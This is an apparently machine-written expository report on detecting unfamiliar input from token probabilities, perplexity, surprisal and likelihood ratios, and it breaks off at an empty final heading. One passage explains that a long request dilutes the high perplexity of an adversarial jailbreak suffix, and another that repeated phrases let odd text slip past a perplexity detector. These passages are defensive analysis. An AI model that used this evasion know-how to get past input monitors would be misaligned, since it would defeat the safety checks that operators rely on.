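# Token probabilities as signs of unfamiliar input, and why AI providers withhold them

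## Token probabilities, perplexity and three meanings of "unfamiliar"

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It processes a passage as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and at every position it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, a chat system uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model also computes these probabilities for text it is given, so one can check how probable each actual token was. Researchers have long hoped to use this as a warning. If the tokens of an input are improbable, or if the model spreads probability across many tokens when it answers, the input may be unfamiliar and the answer may deserve less trust.

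Whether the hope is justified depends on which probability one reads and on what "unfamiliar" means.

### From scores to probabilities

The network produces a logit, a raw score that can be any real number, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $u_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to 1.

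$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Software can also divide every logit by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. With the same logits, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. A reported probability therefore means little without the temperature used to compute it.

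Practitioners usually work with the natural logarithm of the probability, the log-probability or logprob. A certain token has a logprob of 0, a token with probability 0.5 has −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has −4.61. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole text $x$ is a product, each token's probability given the tokens before it, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

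$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, before anyone looks at which token came:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For the four words above, the entropy is about 1.21 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Four equally likely words would give the maximum, 1.39, and a single certain word would give 0. The entropy is the same whichever word comes next, but the logprob is about −2.5 for "that" and about −0.8 for "all". The two measures differ most when a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the text continues with another, so that entropy is close to zero but the surprise is large.

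### Perplexity

Every further token multiplies in another number below 1, so a long text has a tiny probability however ordinary it is. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), a comparison of detectors for unusual text, includes a trial of the raw probability of a sentence as a score, and the comparison found it highly sensitive to length. Perplexity gets round this by averaging over the $N$ tokens before it exponentiates:

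$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model assigns the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.01 to the four tokens of a text, the logprobs are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −4.61. Their sum is −7.38 and their mean is about −1.84, so the perplexity is $e^{1.84}$, or about 6.3. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the (geometric) average number of real choices open to the model at each step, so this text was about as hard to predict as if the model had been choosing among six equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is 1 when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1, and it equals the vocabulary size when the model always gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

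The perplexity in this example comes mostly from one token, and without that token it would be 2.5. In a document of a thousand tokens, a token with the same probability of 0.01 would shift the mean logprob by only a few thousandths. That is too little to notice, even if the token were the one misspelled drug in a prescription. Averaging corrects for length but hides local oddities.

A perplexity of 40 is high or low only in comparison with other texts of similar length under the same model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a guide to testing these systems, points out that models cut text into tokens differently, so both the number of tokens in a document and the difficulty of predicting each one vary from model to model. One remedy is to use bits per byte, which is the total negative logprob in base 2 divided by the length of the text in bytes.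 Length matters because the first few tokens of a text have little or no context before them and are hard for any model to predict, which can make a short prompt look stranger than a long one in the same style.

The way language models are trained gives a reason to expect a link between perplexity and familiarity. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the network to lower the average negative logprob of the true next token across an enormous body of text. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so kinds of text that were plentiful in training should have lower perplexity than kinds that were scarce. But commercial chat models then go through two further stages, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as instruction tuning and preference alignment. Preference alignment trains the model to produce responses that people prefer, not to predict existing text. This is a reason to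 be cautious about treating a chat model's probabilities as estimates of how often something occurs in the world.

### The probability of the input and the distribution over answers

The probability of an input $x$, written $p(x)$, measures how expected the input is as a piece of text. The distribution over answers $y$, written $p(y \mid x)$, describes what the model would write in response. The two are easy to confuse because a language model computes both by the same mechanism.

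The logprobs of the prompt's own tokens (prompt logprobs) add up to $\log p(x)$. A single pass over the input can yield all of them, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* sets out, because the network makes a prediction at every position along the way. The logprobs of the tokens that the model generates (output logprobs) add up to the log-probability of that one answer:

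$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should have a high probability as the next token, and "Darwin" should have a high probability after it. The logarithms of these probabilities are output logprobs. Only the prompt logprobs are evidence of how common the question itself is as a piece of English.

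Either quantity can be high while the other is low. "Wot iz teh captial of Frnace" is an improbable string, but a competent model will put nearly all its probability on "Paris". "My neighbour's daughter is called" is an ordinary phrase, but no model should give a high probability to any one name after it.

Token probabilities from a deployed system are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the operator usually places a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not see, ahead of the user's text. The model then computes the probability of the user's words given those instructions, so a long preamble about airline tickets makes a question about airline tickets less surprising. Second, the output logprobs of one answer capture only part of $p(y \mid x)$. "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" and "It was Darwin" share the probability of a single fact, so each can have a low probability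 even when the model assigns nearly all of its probability to answers that name Darwin. Entropy over the next token has the same weakness, and it also does not separate ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) from the existence of many good replies (aleatoric uncertainty).

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* divides detection methods into two kinds. Density methods score an input by $p(x)$, while what it calls calibration methods score it by the confidence of a prediction, $p(y \mid x)$. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the second approach in principle. A classifier that has only learned to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog happens to match trucks on the features that separate them from cars. The classifier's uncertainty is about whether to label the input a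 car or a truck, not whether it is either one. Their evidence comes from image classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A language model can write "this is a dog", so the objection applies to it only in part, but the two kinds of uncertainty are still different.

### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

The usual technical term for an unfamiliar input is out-of-distribution (OOD), which means that the input is unlike those in some reference set. The term is unclear unless the reference set is specified, and people who worry about unfamiliar inputs mean at least three different things by "unfamiliar".

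In the most literal sense, an input is unfamiliar if it is rare in the model's training data. This is also the hardest sense to check. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says that little research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection deals with large language models, mainly because their training corpora are so large that it is hard to tell what a model has not seen. Outsiders often cannot inspect the data anyway. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, describes the common workaround of collecting text published after a certain date. This is a crude stand-in because new text may closely resemble the training data, as next month's football report would. The collection also becomes obsolete with each new model.

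An input may instead be unlike the inputs of one particular application, which serve as an explicit reference set. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as OOD when its probability under the distribution of normal inputs, $p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x)$, falls below a small number $\epsilon$, and gives the example of a cooking recipe sent to a summarizer of news articles. The boundary between normal and OOD inputs can be hard to set. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports that an image classifier's accuracy falls from 94% on the original photographs to 80%, 55% and 38% as their brightness is artificially increased, with no obvious point at which the photographs stop being normal. Some researchers also distinguish changes to the features that determine the right answer (semantic shift) from changes only to things like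 genre and style.

Or an input may be beyond what the model knows or can do. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is what people who monitor a system for safety actually care about. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which its output matches the truth $\Omega(x)$:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Everything else is "out of model scope". The boundary depends on the model, so changing the network moves it even if the training data and the application stay the same. The phrase doesn't have a fixed meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), a study of aircraft landing software, uses it for inputs whose representation inside the network lacks the features on which the prediction relies. This criterion is based on the network's internal workings, not on whether its answer was right.

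To see how the three meanings differ, suppose an airline runs its booking chat on a general-purpose language model with no access to live flight data.

- A passenger pastes in a booking record in the airline's own unpublished layout and asks what date it contains. The training data held next to nothing in this layout. The chat receives such records all day, and the date is there to be read off. The input is unfamiliar only in the first sense.
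- Someone asks for a pancake recipe. The web is full of them and the model will write a decent one, but the airline's logs contain no such request. This is unfamiliar only in the second sense.
- A passenger asks whether tomorrow's flight will be late. The sentence is commonplace on the web and in this chat, and the model has no means of knowing. Only the third sense applies. (If the model replies that it cannot tell, one may fairly count the answer as correct. The third sense always depends on what counts as success.)

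Real systems can also perform well on out-of-distribution (OOD) text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that a classifier trained to tell praise from complaint in short film reviews was 93.8% accurate on new film reviews and 94.4% accurate on reviews of local businesses, which were OOD by construction. An alarm that flagged every business review would have correctly identified OOD input but would not have helped the operator.

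One hypothesis is that each signal corresponds to a different meaning of "unfamiliar". The model's own $p(x)$ would indicate how rare the input was in training, $p(x)$ under a second model fitted to the application's past inputs would indicate how unusual the input is for the application, and $p(y \mid x)$ would indicate the limits of the model's knowledge. The density detector in that 2021 comparison used the second signal. It was a small language model (GPT-2) that the researchers had further trained on the reference texts, so its successes do not show that a large chat model's own perplexity on a prompt would work equally well.

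### How researchers score a detector

A detector turns an input into a single score, such as its perplexity, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. With perplexity, a lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. Comparing thresholds requires knowing whether high or low scores indicate unfamiliar input. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* omits the minus sign from the perplexity formula, so the quantity it calls perplexity is actually the reciprocal, and low values indicate unfamiliar texts.

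The most common summary, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose four familiar inputs have perplexities of 8, 12, 15 and 30, and four OOD inputs have 14, 35, 40 and 60. The OOD input scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score familiar inputs higher than OOD ones.

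An operator has to pick a threshold, so papers report an error rate at a fixed detection rate. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses this definition.

Many other papers apply the 95% to the opposite class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a widely used detector called ODIN, treats familiar inputs as the positive class. The threshold is set so that 95% of them pass, and the reported figure is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold in the same way. Papers using either convention call the result the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond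 AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, reviewed the usage and found that some papers never state which class they mean. The eight perplexities above show how the choice of class changes the result, with 100% in place of 95% because the set is so small. Catching all four OOD inputs requires a threshold below 14, which also flags two of the four familiar inputs, a rate of 50%. Letting all four familiar inputs pass requires a threshold above 30, which also lets through one of the four OOD inputs, a rate of 25%. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

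A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran ODIN on a classifier of everyday objects, using a single threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images. It missed 4% of the OOD images from one collection, 11% from a second and 51% from a third, which consisted of house numbers, even though the AUROC for that third collection was 0.90. Benchmarks often allow a new threshold for each collection, but a deployed system has only one, which someone has to choose before the unfamiliar inputs arrive.

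The problem is worse when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise about fifty false alarms for each OOD input it catches.

Researchers can use these measures to test whether prompt logprobs, output logprobs or anything built on them track any of the three kinds of unfamiliarity. They can do this with any model whose parameters they can download, but not with many of the most widely used models, because the companies that provide those models return few logprobs or none. The other question in this report is why the companies restrict them.

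## What the probability of an input shows

A low $p(x)$ should indicate unfamiliar text because the probabilities of all possible texts must sum to 1. When training raises the probability of familiar texts, it lowers the probability of others, so text unlike anything in the training set should end up with a very low probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1994 paper by Bishop and describes how a cautious system could use it, by fitting a separate model to a classifier's training inputs and declining to classify any input to which that model assigns a low probability.

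The argument has a gap, because an unfamiliar text can be more probable than any single familiar text even when unfamiliar texts together have very little probability. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

### Perplexity and confidence on fourteen pairs of datasets

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He used 14 pairs of English datasets, treating one dataset in each pair as the reference set and the other as OOD. They gave every text two scores, using models that are tiny by present standards. The first score was the text's perplexity under GPT-2 (117 million parameters) after further training on the reference set. The second was the confidence of RoBERTa, a network of similar size that they trained to label the reference texts, measured as the probability it gave to its top label.

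Input can differ from a system's training data through a background shift, which changes only features that are independent of the label, or a semantic shift, which introduces classes the system never learned. Going from film reviews to book reviews is mostly a background shift, because "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise while "book" replaces "movie". A semantic shift occurs when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, which fits none of its classes.

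Perplexity outperformed confidence in 11 of the 12 comparisons on background shift. With short film reviews (SST-2) as the reference set and longer ones (IMDB) as OOD, its AUROC was 0.979, against 0.662 for confidence. Confidence did better on both semantic shifts. With the five most common categories of a news collection as the reference set and the other 36 as OOD, perplexity scored 0.602 and confidence 0.789. On Wikipedia entries, split by class in the same way, perplexity scored 0.754 and confidence 0.888.

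The result follows from what each score depends on. Write $\phi_s$ for the semantic features and $\phi_b$ for the background features. If the two are independent, the log-probability of a text is a sum:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(\phi_s(x)) + \log p(\phi_b(x))$$

The classifier's $p(y \mid x)$ depends only on $\phi_s$, because background features are equally common under every label and cancel out. Its confidence therefore hardly changes when only the genre changes. Perplexity also depends on background features, which makes it less useful when the relevant difference is small. For example, a news article on a topic outside the label set shares its house style, sentence structure and most of its vocabulary with articles on topics in the set. Ordinary variation in style, structure and vocabulary can affect perplexity more than the few words that identify the topic.

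Arora, Huang and He also created shifts of known size. When they appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to film reviews, the perplexity detector improved as they added more, and the confidence detector improved as they moved more news categories out of the reference set. The gap between the detectors can depend on the model, though. With a larger RoBERTa, the confidence detector did much better on the one background pair on which they tried it, nearly matching perplexity.

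Perplexity's success in the study is less impressive because the vocabularies of the background datasets differ so much that separating them is easy. A simple classifier trained on word counts, with OOD examples to learn from, reached an AUROC of at least 0.967 on all 12 background pairs. Perplexity was also a poor guide to when a classifier's answers would get worse. It separated business reviews from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.987, although the film-review classifier handled both equally well. For SNLI and RTE, two collections of sentence pairs that test whether one sentence follows from another, the AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.946, although a classifier trained on SNLI lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy on RTE. A classifier trained on MNLI, a third such collection, lost 8.3 points on RTE, and there the perplexity detector reached only 0.680.

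### Length, dilution and repetition

Some failures come from a text's length rather than its subject. A text of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a total probability of $10^{-10}$, while one of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. A detector that uses the total would rate the longer text as far stranger, even though that text is much more predictable per token, with a perplexity of 2 against 10.

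Arora, Huang and He measured how much damage this does. They used IMDB reviews, each a full paragraph, as the reference set and SST-2 reviews, each one or two sentences, as OOD. Perplexity, which adjusts for length, separated them with an AUROC of 0.969. When they used the summed logprob instead, without dividing by length, the AUROC fell to nearly 0, which means that almost every OOD text looked more familiar than almost every reference text.

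Dividing by length dilutes the effect of a single unlikely token. Suppose that 199 tokens of a text each have a probability of 0.5 and one has a probability of 0.000001. Without the unlikely token, the perplexity is 2.0, and with it, about 2.14. In a text of 20 tokens, the same token would raise the perplexity to about 3.9. Arora, Huang and He tested a real case, using sentence pairs from MNLI with one word misspelled at random. Perplexity scored 0.439, slightly worse than guessing.

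Dilution also makes some attacks on chat models harder to detect. Attackers sometimes append a string of apparent gibberish, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request because it can make the model comply. These suffixes have very high perplexity. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, an informal study posted on a web forum, repeated an earlier experiment by Alon and Kamfonas in which perplexity under GPT-2 exposed these attacks when the prompts were short. The post's simple model treats an attack prompt as a request with a perplexity of about 10 followed by a suffix of about 28 tokens with a perplexity of about 25,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of roughly 1,600 if the request is 15 tokens long, but only about 12 if the request is a thousand tokens long, which is barely distinguishable from a prompt with no suffix. In the measured prompts, too,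 attacks became hard to tell from plain requests near a thousand tokens.

Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model gives a high probability to each further copy of a phrase that has already appeared two or three times. If 20 tokens have a mean logprob of −3 and a repeated phrase then adds 20 more at −0.3, the perplexity drops from 20 to about 5. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports an AUROC of 0.196 for MNLI examples with the phrase "and true is true" appended five times, and 0.045 for examples in which the second sentence copied the first except for one word, swapped for its opposite. Both scores are below 0.5 because GPT-2 generally gave these odd texts lower perplexity than normal ones. As the researchers point out, someone could slip an odd text past a perplexity detector by padding it with repeated phrases.

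### Surprise at single tokens

One way to avoid the dilution caused by averaging is to look at each token's surprisal, its negative logprob, separately. A token with a probability of 0.000001 has a surprisal of 13.8, which stands out in a text of any length if every other token has a surprisal of 0.69.

But a token can have a low probability either because many tokens were plausible or because the model expected a different one. Suppose that a sentence has reached a point where a hundred names are equally likely. Whichever name comes next has a probability of 0.01. Now suppose that the model gives one word a probability of 0.99 and another word 0.01, and the less likely word comes next. Both tokens have a surprisal of 4.6, but only the second is odd, because in the first case any name would have been improbable.

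Subtracting the entropy at that position from the surprisal corrects for this. The hundred names have an entropy of 4.6, so the difference is 0. In the other case the entropy is about 0.06, and the difference is about 4.5. Zero is a natural baseline because tokens drawn from the model's own distribution have an average surprisal equal to the entropy. The forum post calls this difference, scaled by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, "surprise-surprise". In its test of attack prompts on GPT-2, the entropy was about the same in the request and the gibberish suffix, but the surprisal was much higher in the suffix. The difference separated the two parts better than surprisal alone.

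Another measure, oddballness, compares the token that came with the tokens that were more probable. For a token with probability $p(x_t)$ at a position where the candidates have probabilities $p_j$, its simplest form is

$$\mathrm{oddballness}(x_t) = \sum_j \max\bigl(0,\; p_j - p(x_t)\bigr)$$

Oddballness adds up how much more probable each higher-ranked candidate was than the actual token. The hundred equally likely names score 0, and the word that appeared instead of a 0.99 favourite scores 0.98. Because the measure always lies between 0 and 1, one very improbable token cannot dominate a sum the way it can with logprobs. Oddballness requires only the probabilities of the tokens that ranked above the actual one, while the entropy correction requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

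Token-level scores are suited to finding misspellings, corrupted passages and inserted gibberish. The evidence in the forum post comes from one small model and one kind of attack, and it has not been peer-reviewed. However they are calculated, token-level scores miss text that is unfamiliar only as a whole. For example, a well-written pancake recipe sent to a news summarizer contains hardly any tokens that are unusual in context, so detecting it requires a score for the whole text.

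### Why foreign data can be more probable than familiar data

The strongest evidence against using whole-input probability to detect unfamiliar input comes from images, where length has no effect because every image in a test has the same number of pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the probability it assigned to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They reported surprise in bits per dimension, which is averaged over all the colour values in an image, much as perplexity is based on an average over tokens. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39, so the model assigned higher probability to the house numbers, even though it had not been trained on any. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, the difference of 1.07 bits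 adds up to about 3,300 bits, which makes a typical house-number image about $2^{3300}$ times as probable as a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other kinds of image model gave the same result as Glow, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets, and stopping the training earlier did not help. The effect ran in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher probability.

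A biased coin shows how this can happen with a perfect model. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, a hundred tosses will typically give about 60 heads and 40 tails. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-30}$. A sequence of a hundred heads has a probability of about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$, ten million times higher, yet anyone who saw it would rightly suspect a different coin. Typical results are still far more likely overall because so many different sequences have about 60 heads.

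Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put this in general form. Let a model $p_\theta$ score inputs from some source $Q$. The average log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H(Q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

$H(Q)$ is the entropy of the source, the surprise that would remain even for a model that matched $Q$ exactly. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise that comes from using $p_\theta$ instead of $Q$. The divergence is never negative and is the part that reflects unfamiliarity, but the score also includes the entropy. For tosses of the coin above, the entropy is 0.67 nats per toss and the divergence is 0, so the average logprob is −0.67. For a source that only gives heads, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is 0.51, so the average is −0.51. The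 foreign source scores higher because its lower entropy outweighs its higher divergence. The formula also explains the one-way effect. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles, so their lower entropy raises their score whichever dataset the model was trained on.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, had already found the pattern by experiment. They scored a dozen image collections with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single flat colour were the most probable, followed by handwritten characters on empty backgrounds, and random noise was the least probable. To check that simplicity was the cause, they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks until only one colour remained, and the log-probability rose at each step. They then compressed the images with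 ordinary lossless software and compared the file sizes with the models' log-probabilities. For the models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was stronger than −0.9. A detector that used only the compressed size would have performed about the same as one that used the generative model.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (February 2026) ran the test in the opposite direction, adding random noise to the foreign images to raise their entropy. Detection stayed poor with very little noise, but above a modest level the AUROC rose quickly towards 1. This is good support for the entropy explanation. Using the method in practice would mean adding more noise to foreign inputs than to familiar ones, which requires some other clue to which inputs are foreign.

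The repeated phrases to which GPT-2 assigned misleadingly high probabilities are an example of the same phenomenon in text. Boilerplate, lists, song choruses and simple sentences have low entropy, so a model may predict them easily even if it has never seen that particular kind of text.

### Dividing one probability by another

Serrà and colleagues used the compressor to correct the score for simplicity, subtracting an input's compressed size in bits from the model's surprise in bits. An input therefore counts as foreign if it takes more bits to encode with the trained model than with a general-purpose compressor. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950, and for flat-colour images from 0.024 to 1.000. Subtle differences remained hard to detect. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes of object, the AUROC rose from 0.582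 to 0.736 with Glow but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with a version of PixelCNN.

Subtracting a compressed size may look like a trick, but it is a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs $L(x)$ bits for an input behaves like a model that gives the input a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$, and subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities. The general argument for such a ratio comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that every input comes either from the reference distribution $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ or from some foreign distribution $p_{\mathrm{out}}$. Then the odds that an input is foreign are

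$$\frac{P(\text{foreign} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)} \times \frac{P(\text{foreign})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

The last factor is the same for every input, so the ranking depends only on the ratio $p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more foreign inputs at the same rate of false alarms.

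The difficulty is that nobody knows $p_{\mathrm{out}}$. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, point out that a detector based on plain likelihood makes a choice here too. It amounts to assuming that $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the same for every possible text, as if foreign inputs came from a monkey at a typewriter. Real foreign inputs are mostly sensible language about something else. So they propose a pretrained language model as the stand-in for $p_{\mathrm{out}}$, and the same model after further training on the reference set (fine-tuning) as $p_{\mathrm{in}}$. The score is

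$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)}$$

In an invented example, a legal contract from the reference domain has a mean logprob of −3.0 under the base model and −2.2 under the fine-tuned one. A nursery rhyme, which is simple but foreign to that domain, has −1.5 and −1.6. The fine-tuned model's perplexity is about 9 for the contract and 5 for the rhyme, so the rhyme looks more familiar by likelihood alone. Subtracting the fine-tuned logprob from the base one gives a log-likelihood ratio of −0.8 for the contract and +0.1 for the rhyme. The higher ratio correctly marks the rhyme as foreign, because fine-tuning made the contract much more predictable but not the rhyme.

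The decomposition of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem shows why this works. Applying it once to each model and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log S(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ft}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{base}})$$

The entropy of the source cancels out, so the result depends only on whether the foreign source lies further from the fine-tuned model than from the base model. The method can therefore fail when a kind of text is equally unfamiliar to both models, because the two divergences may be large and nearly equal, and their difference then carries little information.

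### The ratio tested on language models

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on the open-weight models Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). In their most striking result, the reference set was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups, and the OOD set was the SST-2 film reviews. With Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.008 for plain likelihood and 1.000 for the ratio.

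Text length probably explains the figure of 0.008, despite its resemblance to the house-number result. The paper defines the likelihood of a text as the product of its token probabilities, without dividing by length, and newsgroup posts are much longer than one-line reviews. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the figure to length, and their other results fit that explanation. Several other collections of short texts also produced AUROCs close to 0, while the paragraph-long IMDB reviews produced 0.755. Arora, Huang and He saw the same collapse when they replaced perplexity with the summed logprob. The contrast between 0.008 and 1.000 therefore overstates what the ratio adds, because dividing by length alone would have avoided most of the failure. The comparison also omits the natural baseline, the perplexity of the fine-tuned model.

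The ratio is also a product over tokens, but length distorts it less. In the example above, the logarithm of the ratio is further below zero for a longer contract and further above zero for a longer rhyme, so length widens the gap between them. Length causes a problem only if fine-tuning also makes the foreign text more predictable, because both logarithms are then on the same side of zero and their sizes depend on length.

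A perfect score on 20 Newsgroups isn't rare either. An earlier method that measures distances between hidden states had already reached 1.000 against the same film reviews. Harder tests take familiar and unfamiliar inputs from the same domain. Zhang and colleagues used three collections of short requests to digital assistants and held out some types of request as OOD. The requests are broadly similar in length, and plain likelihood did fairly well. The figures are for Llama-2-7B.

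| Collection | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

The ratio helped every time, by a useful but modest amount. On CLINC150, which has 150 familiar classes, a detector with access to the class labels reached 0.982. The 13-billion-parameter model did no better there than the 7-billion one (0.915). The researchers argue that the method improves with scale, because an earlier team found it weak with GPT-2, but their own results with two sizes of Llama show no steady gain.

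A much smaller model may do as well. In *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) note that a pretrained model has been trained on text of every genre, so inputs from outside the reference set may not be new to it, and fine-tuning may not make them look unfamiliar. They compared a fine-tuned GPT-2 with a network of the same design trained from scratch on the reference set alone, using perplexity as the score. The network trained from scratch detected outside inputs better on all three collections of short texts, with 0.917 against 0.898 on CLINC150, 0.966 against 0.927 on film reviews and 0.991 against 0.987 on ROSTD. Training it to imitate the fine-tuned model raised the figures slightly further. The 0.917 on CLINC150 matches the ratio's result with a model some sixty times larger, but the comparison is loose because the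 two papers may have divided the data differently.

The ratio can fail on spam, as the formula predicts. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on legitimate messages only and treated spam as OOD. On a collection of emails from the company Enron, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.721 to 0.991. On text messages, it lowered the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.866, and to 0.810 with the larger Llama. They attribute the drop to spammers misspelling words on purpose to get past filters. Unlike ordinary text on another subject, misspelled messages are improbable under the base model too, so dividing one model's probability by the other's removes the evidence that the messages are unfamiliar. Replacing the base model with one fine-tuned on spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but that detector had been trained on examples of spam.

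### Short questions

Questions put to a specialised assistant were the hardest case. A question is short and contains few clues, so Zhang and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model write an answer and computed the ratio for that answer. They hoped that a specialised model would answer questions outside its field oddly. For example, MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on maths problems, was asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. It wrote that 30 of 50 states have them, calculated that this is 60%, then took 60% of 50 and gave 30 as the answer.

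They computed the ratio for the question alone, the answer alone, and the answer given the question. A fourth version, for the question and answer together, also had mixed results. The foreign questions came from three general collections.

| Fine-tuned model | Foreign questions | Question | Answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B (maths) | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
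| MetaMath-7B (maths) | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| MetaMath-7B (maths) | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| law-chat-7B | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| law-chat-7B | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| law-chat-7B | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | below 0.01 |
| medicine-chat-7B | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| medicine-chat-7B | BoolQ | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| medicine-chat-7B | PIQA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

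Each of the three versions of the ratio is the best in some rows, but two of them are badly inverted in others. The paper recommends the ratio for the answer alone, which it says always exceeds 0.5. That version is the steadiest, but in the full results it falls to 0.496 for the larger MetaMath when a different set of maths problems is the reference, and several other values are close to chance. To pick the best version for a new assistant, an operator would need a sample of the foreign questions it will receive, and the operator doesn't have one.

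### What the ratio requires

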